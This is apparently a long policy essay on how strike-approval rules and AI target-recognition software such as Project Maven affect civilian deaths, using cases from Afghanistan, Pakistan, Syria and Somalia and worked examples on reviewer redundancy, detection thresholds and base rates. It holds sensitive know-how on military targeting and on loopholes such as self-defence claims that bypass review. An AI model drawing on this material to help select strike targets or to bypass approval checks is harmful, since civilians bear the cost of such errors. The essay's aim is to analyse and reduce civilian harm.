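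The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument that extra people can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001 could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error is a single fault that can defeat the whole system. For example, each additional guard could be an infiltrator, as Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* explains. Social shirking is the same as loafing. In overcompensation, people take greater risks because they believe the extra protection will save them.

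Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, set out the numbers behind the shirking argument. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every member's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force's effectiveness peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. This result assumes that shirking subtracts a fixed amount. In Bunn's alternative, each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. The peak then rises to about 92 per cent, with five guards, and effectiveness never collapses. With a reduction of 5 per cent, the peak approaches 100 per cent. No public data showed which version was closest to reality, and Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to find out. He also noted that a larger force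 can sustain a two-person rule that a small one cannot.

Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the common-mode problem. The simulation does not show how common such failures are in real systems.

The comparison with guards is imperfect because one infiltrator among them can cause a disaster alone, whereas one careless reviewer cannot launch a strike that everyone must approve. An extra reviewer can reduce safety only by changing how others behave. Analysts might submit weaker folders because they expect someone to catch the mistakes, or the existing reviewers might read less carefully. Suppose that a single reviewer misses 10 per cent of invalid targets, and that adding a second makes both more careless but leaves their errors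 independent. The pair will still approve a smaller share of invalid targets than the single reviewer did, as long as each misses less than about 32 per cent, more than triple the original rate, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1.

If their errors are also dependent, the margin is much smaller. Under high dependence, the pair does worse than the single reviewer once each misses more than about 17 per cent. Sagan's warning therefore applies most to reviewers who see each other's verdicts and get no feedback on their own work. The rail simulation and the blind image search suggest that a second reviewer adds protection when the two work separately.

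### From hospitals to targeting

None of these experiments tested people who approve strikes, so their numbers cannot be applied to those people. A 25 per cent drop in detected failures among participants watching an automated system cannot predict how a military lawyer will behave. Armed forces also should not assume that their checks work better just because the stakes are higher. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries generally trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

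The causes of dependence are more likely to transfer, because targeting has the same conditions. Staff pass around a folder that already includes a conclusion, junior people review what senior people want to strike, and several offices check the same database entry. But while two nurses on a hospital ward usually read the same label, an imagery agency and an agency that intercepts communications can bring separate evidence. The agencies' errors may be much less dependent, provided that both have evidence about what the building is for.

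Targeting is harder in other respects. A nurse can often check a wristband or ask the patient, but a reviewer thousands of kilometres from a building can rarely ask the people inside it. Feedback is also scarce, because armed forces seldom investigate strikes on the ground and many wrong approvals never come to light. The monitoring experiment restored people's effort by promising to tell them how they had done, which requires someone to know the right answers. Inserting test cases with known answers is one solution. Airport security does this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which also means that screeners see threats more often. A targeting staff could do the same with training folders that contain false records.

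### Delay and rejected targets

Extra reviewers also reject more valid targets. If each one wrongly objects to a valid target with probability q, and any objection stops the strike, the chance that a valid target fails is:

P(valid target rejected) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently rejects 5 per cent of valid targets (q = 0.05), a rule requiring unanimous approval rejects 14 per cent of them with three reviewers and 23 per cent with five. The increase is smaller when reviewers copy each other, because they repeat the same wrongful objections. Requiring a majority of three instead of unanimity would cut wrongful rejections to less than 1 per cent. But if each reviewer independently approves 10 per cent of invalid targets, the majority rule would approve 28 of every 1,000 invalid targets, compared with 1 under unanimity.

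The same trade-off appeared in Cymek's first experiment, an image-search task. Pairs found far more targets than people working alone, but they also raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6. Among the breast-cancer screening studies that Cymek reviews, some found that a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected, others found no gain, and in one the false alarms outweighed the gain. In targeting, a false alarm could allow a rocket launcher to survive and fire again, or lead analysts to spend another day looking at a real headquarters. A commander may reasonably accept many such delays to save a clinic, but how many depends on the danger that the target poses.

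Even short checks add up. In the children's hospital, a double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, and Westbrook and colleagues questioned whether the benefit justified the time. Reviewing a target can take much longer. If three reviewers need two hours each and work one after another, the approval takes six hours, during which the gunmen may leave or a family may return home. If they work at the same time, they can't see each other's verdicts while reviewing, and the approval takes about two hours plus any time needed to settle disagreements. But three qualified people must be free at once, and Zhao and colleagues found that hospital staff sometimes skipped double-checks because no second nurse was available.

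## What happened when approval rules were tightened or loosened

Changes in US approval rules can help test whether stricter approval saves civilians in a war, which experiments on how nurses and image searchers check things cannot do. The United States tightened its rules in Afghanistan in 2009 and, between about 2011 and 2013, for drone strikes outside declared war zones. It loosened them in 2017 and again in 2025. If stricter approval saves civilians, civilian deaths per strike or per firefight should fall after the tightening and rise after the loosening.

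In the available figures, recorded civilian deaths fall after approval rules are tightened and rise after they are loosened. But commanders tend to change the rules when a war is already changing, so the rule is rarely the only difference. A force may kill fewer civilians because it strikes less often or because its targets have moved to less populated areas. The recorded number can also fall because fewer reporters reach the strike sites.

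### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

By the end of 2008, the United States and its allies had caused nearly 40 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan, according to UN data cited by Reid in *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), issued a tactical directive on the use of force. In the passages that ISAF released, quoted in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017), he told leaders at all levels to scrutinise and limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to die, and acknowledged that this would put troops at risk. According to Fox News (2015), Afghan forces also had to accompany troops entering homes, and the rules made an exception for self-defence when troops' lives were in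 danger.

The directive set stricter criteria for strikes but did not require an additional sign-off. Before bombing a house, an officer now had to consider both whether the strike was lawful and whether its benefits justified the Afghan support it might lose.

Felter and Shapiro report that over the following year, casualties attributed to US, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. They also used ISAF's records to adjust for the amount of fighting. ISAF killed or wounded about four civilians for every 100 combat incidents before the directive and about two afterwards. Insurgents harmed about 15 per 100 in both periods.

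*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a declassified study that US commanders supported, reports that the number of civilians harmed by the coalition stayed roughly constant through 2009 and the first half of 2010. It fell only relative to troop numbers and the pace of operations, both of which had grown. Casualties from air strikes went down, but casualties from direct fire and from "escalation of force", such as shootings at checkpoints, went up. Escalation of force, which stricter approval of air strikes could not have prevented, became the largest single source of coalition-caused harm.

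The directive's wording probably contributed little to the fall in casualties. ISAF's casualty rate began to fall in late May 2009, more than a month before McChrystal issued the directive. Felter and Shapiro plotted a four-week moving average, which might shift the apparent start of the fall by a couple of weeks but not by five. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* also notes that the text differed little from earlier directives, under which incidents had kept rising. Both works emphasize McChrystal's persistent attention to the subject more than the wording, and Felter and Shapiro date that attention to the weeks when the fall began.

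Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Combat incidents rose through the summer of 2009, and if many of the new ones were brief exchanges of fire away from villages, the rate per incident would have dropped without anyone taking more care. More attention from headquarters may also have changed reporting. It could have brought more cases to light, which would hide an improvement, or made units reluctant to report them. One Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that fear of getting the unit into trouble was a major reason for compliance.

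There is fairly good evidence that sustained pressure from senior leaders reduced deaths from air strikes, but weaker evidence that the total number of civilians harmed by the coalition fell by much.

### Did the restrictions cost soldiers' lives?

Many soldiers thought so. Another Ranger officer described a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound and had one man seriously wounded. The platoon's weapons could not get through the thick walls, so it asked for a Hellfire missile from a supporting helicopter. Headquarters refused and ordered the platoon to withdraw. A British non-commissioned officer in Helmand complained that people were shooting at his men, who were not allowed to shoot back.

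Felter and Shapiro, who support the policy, concede that it protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians. They think this probably contributed to the sharp rise in total civilian deaths that year, because insurgents caused most of them. If so, refusing an air strike could spare a family in one compound but let gunmen escape and kill another family with a bomb a week later.

Some of the restrictions that soldiers resented came from mid-level commanders, who added "clarifying" guidance that troops found stricter than the directive itself. Troops who received no air support in a firefight at Ganjgal in September 2009 believed that the directive had prevented it. The directive permitted force in those circumstances, and a military investigation blamed a breakdown in communications at the unit's higher headquarters. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, he kept the emphasis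 on protecting civilians but forbade subordinates to add restrictions of their own.

The figures on soldiers' deaths do not show that tighter rules generally led to more of them. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* compares 2006, before the first tactical directive, with 2012. Troop deaths per ground engagement were 7 per cent lower in 2012, and ISAF-caused civilian deaths were 69 per cent lower. A shortage of air support should have raised troop deaths in firefights. But much else changed between the two years, including where the coalition was fighting, and better protection or medical care could have offset some deaths caused by the rules.

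Restraint may also have saved soldiers by making fewer enemies. Shapiro, who presented research on this with Felter and others, estimated that avoiding ten average incidents of civilian harm in Helmand would mean six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty, RFE/RL reported. A separate ISAF study found that attacks stayed higher for fourteen weeks after the coalition killed civilians. This benefit depends on villagers being able to tell troops where the bombs are, and Felter and Shapiro do not expect it in a conventional war between states.

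The averages make large overall harm to troops unlikely, but they can't be used to tell what happened in a particular case. The wounded Ranger's platoon, for example, might well have been safer with the missile.

### "Near certainty" in Pakistan

For drone strikes outside declared war zones, the Obama administration raised the required level of certainty. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, describe the earlier standard as "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. Under the Presidential Policy Guidance, which Obama announced in May 2013, a strike had to meet four conditions:

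- the target was a continuing, imminent threat to Americans;
- capture was not feasible;
- officials were nearly certain that they had identified the target;
- they were nearly certain that no civilians would die.

The new process involved reviews of the target, the operational plan and the law, followed by approval at the policy level. It also shifted the burden of proof, because officials were now supposed to know who the target was. Earlier "signature strikes" had relied on behaviour that looked like terrorism, such as young men exercising at what seemed to be a training camp. Knowing the target's identity was still not enough unless the fourth condition was also met, and War on the Rocks gives the example of a 2011 strike on a tribal council in Datta Khel, North Waziristan.

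Raman and colleagues studied Pakistan using records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled news reports and official statements on each strike. Officials told them the administration had begun applying the standard well before the speech, so they dated the change to July 2011. The table splits their totals at July 2011 and at the date of the speech. The middle row is calculated by subtraction, and the death figures are midpoints between the lowest and highest estimates.

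| Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike | Others killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.4 |

Fewer strikes cannot alone explain this result, because deaths per strike fell by more than 90 per cent. The result also holds without using midpoints. Bennett-Jones, writing for the Bureau, reported that 371 strikes before the speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians, while the 42 strikes after it killed between zero and six.

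It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the standard. Raman and colleagues fitted separate trends to monthly deaths before and after July 2011 and measured the jump between the two lines. The drop was about 12.6 civilian deaths a month using 22 months of data on each side, and 8.5 using 48 months. But on their most cautious calculation, neither drop was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They also found no significant jump in deaths when they analysed individual strikes.

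The choice of July 2011 is also a problem. Raman and colleagues based it partly on the interviews and partly on a search for the sharpest break in the series of deaths. A test for a drop is more likely to find one at a date chosen because deaths dropped there. In their favour, they found no matching jump in the number of strikes, in combatant deaths or in the weather. They included the weather as a check because no policy could have changed it.

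War on the Rocks points out that the United States was also buying better drones, including the Reaper, training more operators and hiring more analysts and linguists. The share of civilians among the dead had already started to fall around the time Obama took office, before the new standard. Either these gradual improvements or a policy that officials phased in over two years would produce a gradual decline like the one in the table. The standard may also have worked through the better drones, by requiring commanders to keep a Reaper overhead longer before they fired.

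Raman and colleagues estimate that the policy prevented 320 deaths, but this is better read as an upper figure because it attributes the entire drop in civilian deaths to the approval standard. There is good evidence that strikes became far less deadly to civilians, provided that news reports from the tribal areas were not much worse after 2011 than before. It is plausible but unproven that the approval standard was the main cause.

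Lushenko, in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, goes further, denying that the standard involved any trade-off with security and proposing to apply it in declared war zones. The table partly supports him, since each strike killed nearly as many other people as before. But the table omits targets that crews watched and let go, and strikes fell from about five a month to three after July 2011. Some of that drop may reflect lost opportunities, or there may have been fewer militants left to find. Raman and colleagues themselves wrote that protecting civilians better requires trade-offs that officials may reject because of the risk to their own forces. Strikes in Pakistan, unlike those in Helmand, seldom supported American troops under fire.

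### Avoiding review by claiming self-defence

A strict rule for planned strikes may have little effect if a unit can claim an exception. In 2021 The New York Times, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell in Syria, used claims of self-defence to avoid slower review. Their account is evidence that people familiar with the work saw the exception as a loophole, but it includes no comparison that would show how many deaths the practice caused.

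Troops under fire need the self-defence exception, but it leaves open who decides that a threat is imminent and how far from the front line a "defensive" strike may reach. For example, an analyst might see a truck that could be carrying fighters towards a friendly position an hour's drive away. A planned strike would require checks on the truck and the people around it, but calling the strike self-defence could let it go ahead in minutes.

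A 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, shows how weak the remaining check can be. Hathaway and Khan recount that local partner forces asked for air support when ISIS attacked them. The US ground commander approved the strike after receiving mistaken confirmation that no civilians were in the area. An analyst then wrote on a secure chat that the aircraft had "just dropped on 50 women and children". The unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties. More than two years later, Central Command acknowledged that the strike had killed four civilians and sixteen fighters, but did not classify another sixty of the dead as civilians.

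Anyone evaluating a new approval rule has to count every strike, including those the rule exempts. If a force tightens the rules for planned strikes and its units respond by calling more strikes self-defence, planned strikes will look safer while the total number of deaths stays the same.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Somalia is the most disputed case because the approval rules and the targeting technology changed there within months of each other. The Trump administration loosened the rules in 2017, and that December US forces at Baledogle airbase began using Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software picks out vehicles and people in drone footage. In November 2026 The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published an analysis of what followed, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It found no evidence that the software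 had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts from that analysis. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Based on these minimum death counts, civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

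Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. So even if the software didn't affect accuracy, it could have added to the deaths by helping analysts find more targets, which was one of its purposes. Looser rules could have had the same effect by letting commanders approve more targets.

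According to Bot Mutiny, the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five, but this rise could be due to chance. If those shares mean about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The counts also depend on which reports Airwars includes. According to The Intercept (2020), the group combines military statements with local news, photographs, social media posts and internal documents obtained by journalists. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only cases that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as at least fair. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The minimum of 91 for the whole campaign is lower than the 104 deaths that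 the November 2026 analysis counts in only four years. The newer analysis must therefore include weaker allegations, or Airwars must have revised its records. Either could be reasonable, but if local coverage of strikes improved after 2017, a count that includes weaker allegations would rise faster than the real number of deaths.

The change in the rules alone means that the increase cannot be attributed to Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, the administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration relaxed those conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors.

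The figures would look much the same whether Maven made strikes more dangerous, made no difference, or prevented some of the deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the number of strikes the software aided in Iraq and Syria is classified. Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's concession that Pentagon secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample.

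The comparison also cannot measure the effect of the rules, because December 2017 is the date of the software and the preceding two years include some months under the looser rules. Those two years also include an earlier loosening of the rules. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* cites a report that in 2016 the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops without requiring proof that the target threatened an American. Officials still had to confirm the target's identity and the safety of bystanders.

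Individual cases can show how a mistake happened, but not how common such mistakes were. An Intercept investigation carried by Sahan Journal examined a strike in Somalia under the loosened rules, in which Americans misread what they saw and killed civilians. Even afterwards, they did not know how many people they had killed. Somalia is therefore weak evidence about the effect of loosening or tightening the rules, but it fits the expectation that looser approval brings more strikes and more civilian deaths.

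### US rules since 2025

The United States loosened its rules again after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Public information about the change comes mainly from press reports and officials' remarks. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed a requirement that the White House approve strikes outside designated war zones. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, gained wider authority to approve them itself. Strikes under President Joe Biden had focused on senior operatives, but sustained strikes on lower-level fighters now became standard practice.

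These accounts describe who may approve a strike and whom it may target, but they are less clear about how certain a commander must be that no civilians will die. That standard of certainty was the central change in Obama's policy.

An Africa Command spokeswoman confirmed a link between the directive and the increase in strikes. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's four years and at least 207 between Trump's return to office and mid-2026. For 2025 alone, Long War Journal counts 132 and DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) counts 124, either of which is a record for one year.

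The increase in strikes is easier to establish than its effect on civilians. In 2025 most US strikes in Somalia supported an offensive against Islamic State in the mountains of Puntland. In 2026 the United States shifted its focus back to al-Shabaab, which holds territory in southern and central Somalia. A strike on a mountain hideout may endanger fewer bystanders than one near a farming town, so civilian deaths per strike could rise between those years even if the rules stayed the same.

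Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports an investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, based on Airwars data. The investigation found that air operations in the early months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president it examined. It linked the toll to the rules on authorisation and acceptable harm. But it pooled campaigns in four countries and stopped in May 2025, so the ratio also reflects where the United States was bombing during those few months. Another possible cause is that the Pentagon was cutting its civilian-harm staff in the same period, as The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* describes.

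Better evidence may not arrive, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025. It said the pause was temporary while the new administration settled its policy, but DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) shows that the estimates were still missing in December 2026. The command also no longer gives the location of some strikes, which makes it harder to match a family's account of a death to a particular attack.

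## How software classifies images of possible targets

The figures from Somalia cannot show whether Project Maven's software made strikes more or less accurate, but more is known about how such software handles an image. Maven began with object detection, which means finding and naming things in a picture. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, recalls an early presentation. It used a James Bond chase through a market, with labels appearing on the motorbike, the vehicles and the baskets.

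People now use the name Maven for both a set of target-recognition models and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays their results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the two. The platform also displays a lot of information that no recognition model produced, and at Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Better image recognition could make a model less likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, but it would not correct an outdated database entry on the platform.

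### From image to screen

Suppose that a drone films the street outside the imaginary militia headquarters. A typical detection program handles each frame in five steps:

1. It takes in the frame as a grid of pixels. A satellite image is usually too large to process at once, so the program cuts it into tiles.
2. It marks candidate regions, which are rectangles that may contain an object. If several overlap on the same truck, it keeps the best one.
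3. It gives each region a score for every class it has learned, such as 0.81 for "truck", 0.12 for "car" and 0.07 for "nothing of interest".
4. It compares the highest score with a threshold. The truck stays if the threshold is 0.5 and disappears if it is 0.9.
5. It draws a box around whatever remains, for a person to confirm or reject.

The Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around an object. According to CSIS, a user can select the object, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order a strike from the same screen.

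The program can only return classes its makers gave it. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of Maven's suppliers, once cut its classes to two, people and vehicles, because it found finer distinctions too hard. An object in drone video may cover as few as three pixels. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but a model that returns only "person" cannot distinguish a fighter from a child. Manson stresses that this early case does not represent today's models.

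The model learns its classes from images that people have labelled, so it also learns the labellers' mistakes. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, whose labels were inconsistent. Some volunteers got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against the truth and found that nine in ten detections with that score were correct. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting tool in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while showing 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the result said the tool had been trained on the wrong data.

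### Setting the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a program separates military from civilian objects. Sensitivity is the share of military objects that it flags, and specificity is the share of civilian objects that it does not flag. A program with 90 per cent specificity therefore wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilian objects it examines.

Suppose a program examines 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military. The table uses invented figures to show the same program at three thresholds.

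| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Military buildings flagged | Military buildings missed | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 70% | 49 | 1 | 285 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 98% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program finds 45 of the 50 military buildings. It also flags 10 per cent of the 950 civilian ones, which is 95. That makes 140 flags, and only 45 of them, or 32 per cent, are right. The general formula, where b is the base rate, is:

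Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes 76 false positives but misses 15 more military buildings. Lowering it to 0.3 finds four more military buildings but adds 190 false positives. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, so a force needs a better model or better images to reduce both. For nine in ten flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the program could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 civilian buildings, a specificity of about 99.5 per cent.

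A high accuracy figure can hide these errors. At the middle threshold, the program classifies 900 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, so it is 90 per cent accurate, but most of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be 95 per cent accurate.

As in the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, the share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate. This helps to explain an argument Manson has heard from people planning for a war in the western Pacific. They would tolerate more classification errors in a closed-off area of sea than in a city, because they expect civilian ships to have left. Their reasoning is sound if the ships have left, but if a fishing fleet stays behind, the base rate falls and many more of the flags will be on fishing boats.

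Choosing a threshold is partly a legal decision. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, imagines software that flags people who match a set of indicators. If it flags only those who match every indicator, 99 per cent of the people it flags are real targets, but it misses half of all targets. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians. Wolf argues that a commander must weigh these effects, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers the software's design as well as its user's conduct.

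Someone must measure the error rate before that weighing can be done, and Wolf lists this measurement as a separate precaution. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the number of civilians flagged. For every 1,000 flags, it would avoid wrongly flagging 100 civilians if two in ten flags are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. The law may require the delay in the first case but not in the second, depending on the delay's consequences.

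### Nominating targets or objecting to them

The software described so far nominates targets. A force can instead have people propose the targets and use software only to flag possible mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by decision-support software causes harm only if people act on it. When software nominates targets, its false positives lead reviewers to consider striking civilians they might otherwise never have considered. False alarms from software that only checks people's proposals cause delays and may let a real target escape.

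Suppose instead that staff propose 1,000 buildings, including 50 civilian buildings misidentified as military, and software checks the list. If it flags 90 per cent of the civilian buildings and 10 per cent of the military ones as civilian, it produces 45 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. Only 32 per cent of the flags are correct, the same share as when the software nominated targets. But each of the 95 errors now leads to a second look at a military building, whereas each wrong nomination exposed a civilian building to attack.

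Lewis and Ilachinski recommend four kinds of alert as starting points, based on the patterns of harm they found in past operations:

- people who appear near the target while the operators are concentrating on it;
- differences between the images behind the collateral damage estimate and newer ones;
- a sign that the vehicle on the screen is not the one the crew was following earlier;
- a protected symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that the operators missed.

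The vehicle alert addresses the case of the drone crew that loses a fighter's car in traffic and then follows a family's car instead. The alert for people near the target would help detect civilians who arrive after the damage estimate. Each of the four only needs to detect something that should make a person stop and look again, without establishing who is an enemy.

Software can also compare a target with other records. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always searches the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so users can add other sources, such as phone locations, social media posts or reports from aid workers. A public map that marks a school could be another. The Minab school had its own website, according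 to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times, so this kind of check might have found the school if someone had included the right source. Users choose the sources, the distance and the number of checks. The description comes from Palantir engineers, who gave no error rates.

### Detecting a change

Change detection compares two images of the same place. The software lines them up so that each point on the ground falls in the same position in both, then marks differences above a threshold. A shadow, a harvested field or a different camera angle can also produce a difference. With a low threshold, a new playground will therefore be hard to find among hundreds of trivial changes, and with a high one, the software may miss it.

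The date of the older image matters as much as the quality of the software. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, the Minab school stood inside the perimeter of a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Comparing images from 2020 and 2026 would not show that wall as new. The software can find a mistake in a target folder only if it has an image from the time when someone last established what the building was. An image from last year is enough to detect that a family has just parked outside, but not to reveal a ten-year-old error in the folder.

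### The case for software that can only stop a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, which would put the check in the weapon itself. People would still choose the target, but the missile would carry software that recognises protected symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender. If the software unexpectedly detected one of these in the target area, it would abort the strike and record the event.

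Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would work out whether an attack is permissible. The most advanced prototype they cite is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which applies the laws of war and the rules of engagement to proposed lethal actions. Such a system has to judge proportionality, on which reasonable lawyers may disagree. Recognising a red cross is a much narrower task that requires less interpretation. They conclude that armed forces have a moral duty to develop the narrower system now, with existing technology, whereas the broader one is optional and may introduce fatal errors of its own.

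The main advantage of software that cannot add targets is that it cannot directly cause an attack, though it can wrongly prevent an attack on a real target. This risk is lower if the software alerts an operator than if it makes a missile abort, because the operator can look at the image and dismiss a false alarm. But a missile might be able to abort when a child appears seconds before impact and an operator may have no time to react.

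Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries seeking capabilities in order to reduce civilian harm, though they noted that Australian forces had run field experiments on recognising protected symbols. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* found in 2026 that the US Defense Department had no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they did. It proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that a commander sign off that the software has been validated for local conditions.

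David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes tools that search for nearby civilians but doubts they would be useful in a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a war could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and that important commanders would be in deep bunkers with no civilians around them. Some targets will fit that description, but the Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, the kind of fixed military site that would be on a target list in a large war. The number of targets is also a reason to automate the search for civilians, because people would not have time to do it themselves.

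It is hard to know what software would have changed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. Just Security suggests that an algorithm may have matched the loading of water containers to the pattern of a car bomb, but concedes that nobody outside the military can know how it selected the target. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that Maven played no part. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten victims would have lived if the project had not been delayed. Lewis and Ilachinski, more cautiously, think that several of their proposed alerts could have addressed causes of the mistake. An alert could have drawn attention to the children near the car, but object recognition would have had great difficulty showing that the containers held water.

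### Missing emblems, false emblems and no alert

An emblem detector can only find visible emblems. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mainly mark medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. Most schools, bakeries and homes do not display them. Many aid organisations use their own logos, and Just Security notes that software would have to recognise a large number of them. People can also miss or disregard a visible marking. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a clearly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza.

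An enemy can paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that a symbol does not prove that a place is protected, since the symbol may be false or the place may have lost its protection through military use. They therefore want the software to alert people and let them decide. Galliott and Scholz reply that misuse of the emblem is illegal and that staff can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. In their design, the weapon would also ignore an emblem that people had already considered when they approved the target. This works better for a long-established hospital than for an ambulance that has just arrived.

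The absence of an alert can also give false reassurance. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, but that only ten of those display an emblem. Even if the software detects nine of the ten and raises no false alarms, 991 targets pass without an alert, and 41 of them are civilian. The chance that a target without an alert is civilian is 4.1 per cent, only slightly below the original 5 per cent. If the screen reads "clear" instead of "no protected emblem detected", reviewers may conclude much more than the software found. Experiments on automation bias, which includes failing to act because a machine gave no warning, suggest that some will.

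### How well Maven has performed

The most widely quoted figures are that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Military Times repeated them in 2026 as overall accuracy, with a drop below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they predate two more years of development. *NYT* (York, 2024), a summary of press reports for the Kyiv Independent, describes a narrower test, in which the task was to identify a tank in various types of imagery and the drop to 30 per cent came in snow.

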